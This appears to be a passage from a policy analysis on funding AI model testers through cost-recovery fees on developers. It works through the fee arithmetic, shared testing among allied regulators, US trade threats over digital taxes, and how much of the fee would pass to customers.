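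If each country charged only on domestic revenue, no two regulators would count the same dollar, but this would only divide the bill differently, not reduce the total. Suppose developers earn $100 billion, a tenth of it in each of ten countries, and each regulator needs $25 million. Each regulator could raise that with a tariff of 0.025% on worldwide revenue or 0.25% on the $10 billion earned in its own country. Developers would pay $250 million in total either way.

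The total depends on how many regulators there are and what they spend, so regulators can reduce it by sharing the work. If ten countries' regulators each spent $15 million of their $25 million running the same tests on the same models, they could instead run the tests once for $15 million. Their combined spending would fall from $250 million to $115 million, and the combined tariff would fall to 0.115%.

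Sharing results requires each country to trust the others' testers. Nguyen and colleagues expect officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept international standards from an American body that industry funds. Their proposal reserves seats for allied governments. A tester that other countries trust could therefore save developers more money than any change in the fee base, even if protecting its independence added a few million dollars to its costs.

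Some duplication would remain because governments may refuse to share findings about weapons or hacking, and because models can behave differently in different languages. A second test can also catch the first tester's mistakes.

### Trade objections

Foreign charges on American technology companies, mostly digital services taxes, became a major trade issue in 2025. In a February memorandum, President Trump threatened tariffs on governments whose taxes, fines or regulations discriminated against American companies. He also told the US Trade Representative to consider reopening investigations into the digital taxes of six countries, including Britain and France. In June, Trump broke off trade talks with Canada days before its 3% digital tax was due, and Canada withdrew the tax within two days.

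The objections soon went beyond taxes. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or digital regulations. In December, the US Trade Representative threatened European service companies, including SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral, in response to EU lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives. In February 2026, plans for new trade investigations listed digital services taxes and discrimination against American technology companies as separate subjects.

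None of the disputes above was mainly about a fee that recovers a regulator's costs. When fees came up, they were usually of another kind. In August 2025, for example, the EU promised not to introduce network usage fees, which would make large websites pay telecoms companies for carrying their traffic.

The sums partly explain this. Britain's Digital Services Tax raised about £800 million in 2024/25, almost nine times the £92 million that Ofcom spent on online safety the following year. A government can also show that the fee pays for a particular service.

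A fee on AI developers could still attract the same complaints. When the Trade Representative condemned Britain's tax in 2021, it objected, among other things, that the thresholds caught mostly American companies and that the tax applied to revenue instead of profit. Both would be true of a British fee on large AI developers. You and Bye report that every other specialist developer, including Mistral and the Chinese laboratories, was earning less than $1 billion a year when last measured, so American companies would pay nearly all of the fee.

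Basing the fee on British revenue would at least answer the complaint that Britain was charging for sales made in America. The government could also publish the tester's accounts and apply the same threshold to British companies. These steps would give it a good legal defence, but Trump threatened Canada over a tax that Canada also considered lawful. A government that depends on exports to the United States might reasonably decide that $80 million isn't worth the risk and pay for the tests itself.

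### Whether customers would pay

Companies have often passed digital services taxes on to their business customers. Amazon raised its fees for British sellers by 2% in September 2020, matching the tax rate. Google added a 2% charge for advertisements shown in Britain that November, and 5% for those shown in Austria and Turkey. eBay said it would absorb the British tax.

A company can bear part of a tax even when it adds the tax to customers' bills as a separate charge. Google sells many advertisements by auction, so an advertiser with a fixed budget can respond to a 2% surcharge by bidding less. Google then bears some of the tax.

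Deloitte Taj, a French consultancy, forecast in 2019 that consumers would bear 55% of France's digital tax, businesses that used the platforms 40%, and the large internet companies only 5%. A technology trade association paid for the forecast. Amazon's and Google's actual price changes are better evidence that some of the cost reaches customers, but they don't show how much.

An AI fee would be far smaller. If a developer passed on all of a 0.08% fee, a $20 monthly subscription would rise by 1.6 cents, and ten such fees would add 16 cents. A business that spent $10 million a year on tokens would pay another $8,000, which the developer could add to the invoice as Google does.

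A cost-recovery fee also gives companies less reason to raise prices than a tax at the same rate. Under a 2% tax, each extra $100 of sales costs the company $2. Under a cost-recovery fee, extra sales also increase the total revenue that the regulator divides its costs by, so the tariff falls slightly. If other companies' sales stay the same, the cost of one more dollar of revenue is:

extra fee = tariff × (1 − the company's share of all payers' revenue)

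At a tariff of 0.08%, an extra $100 of sales adds about 3 cents to the fee of a company with a 63% share and almost 8 cents to the fee of a company with a 1% share. If either company takes the sale from another payer, total revenue doesn't change, so its fee rises by the full 8 cents.

The largest developer therefore has the least reason to raise prices because of the fee, and smaller developers would struggle to charge more than it does. The Straits Times credited aggressive price cuts with helping OpenAI regain momentum in 2026. While developers compete on price, their owners will probably bear most of a 0.08% fee on subscriptions, and large business customers are the most likely to see it on a bill.
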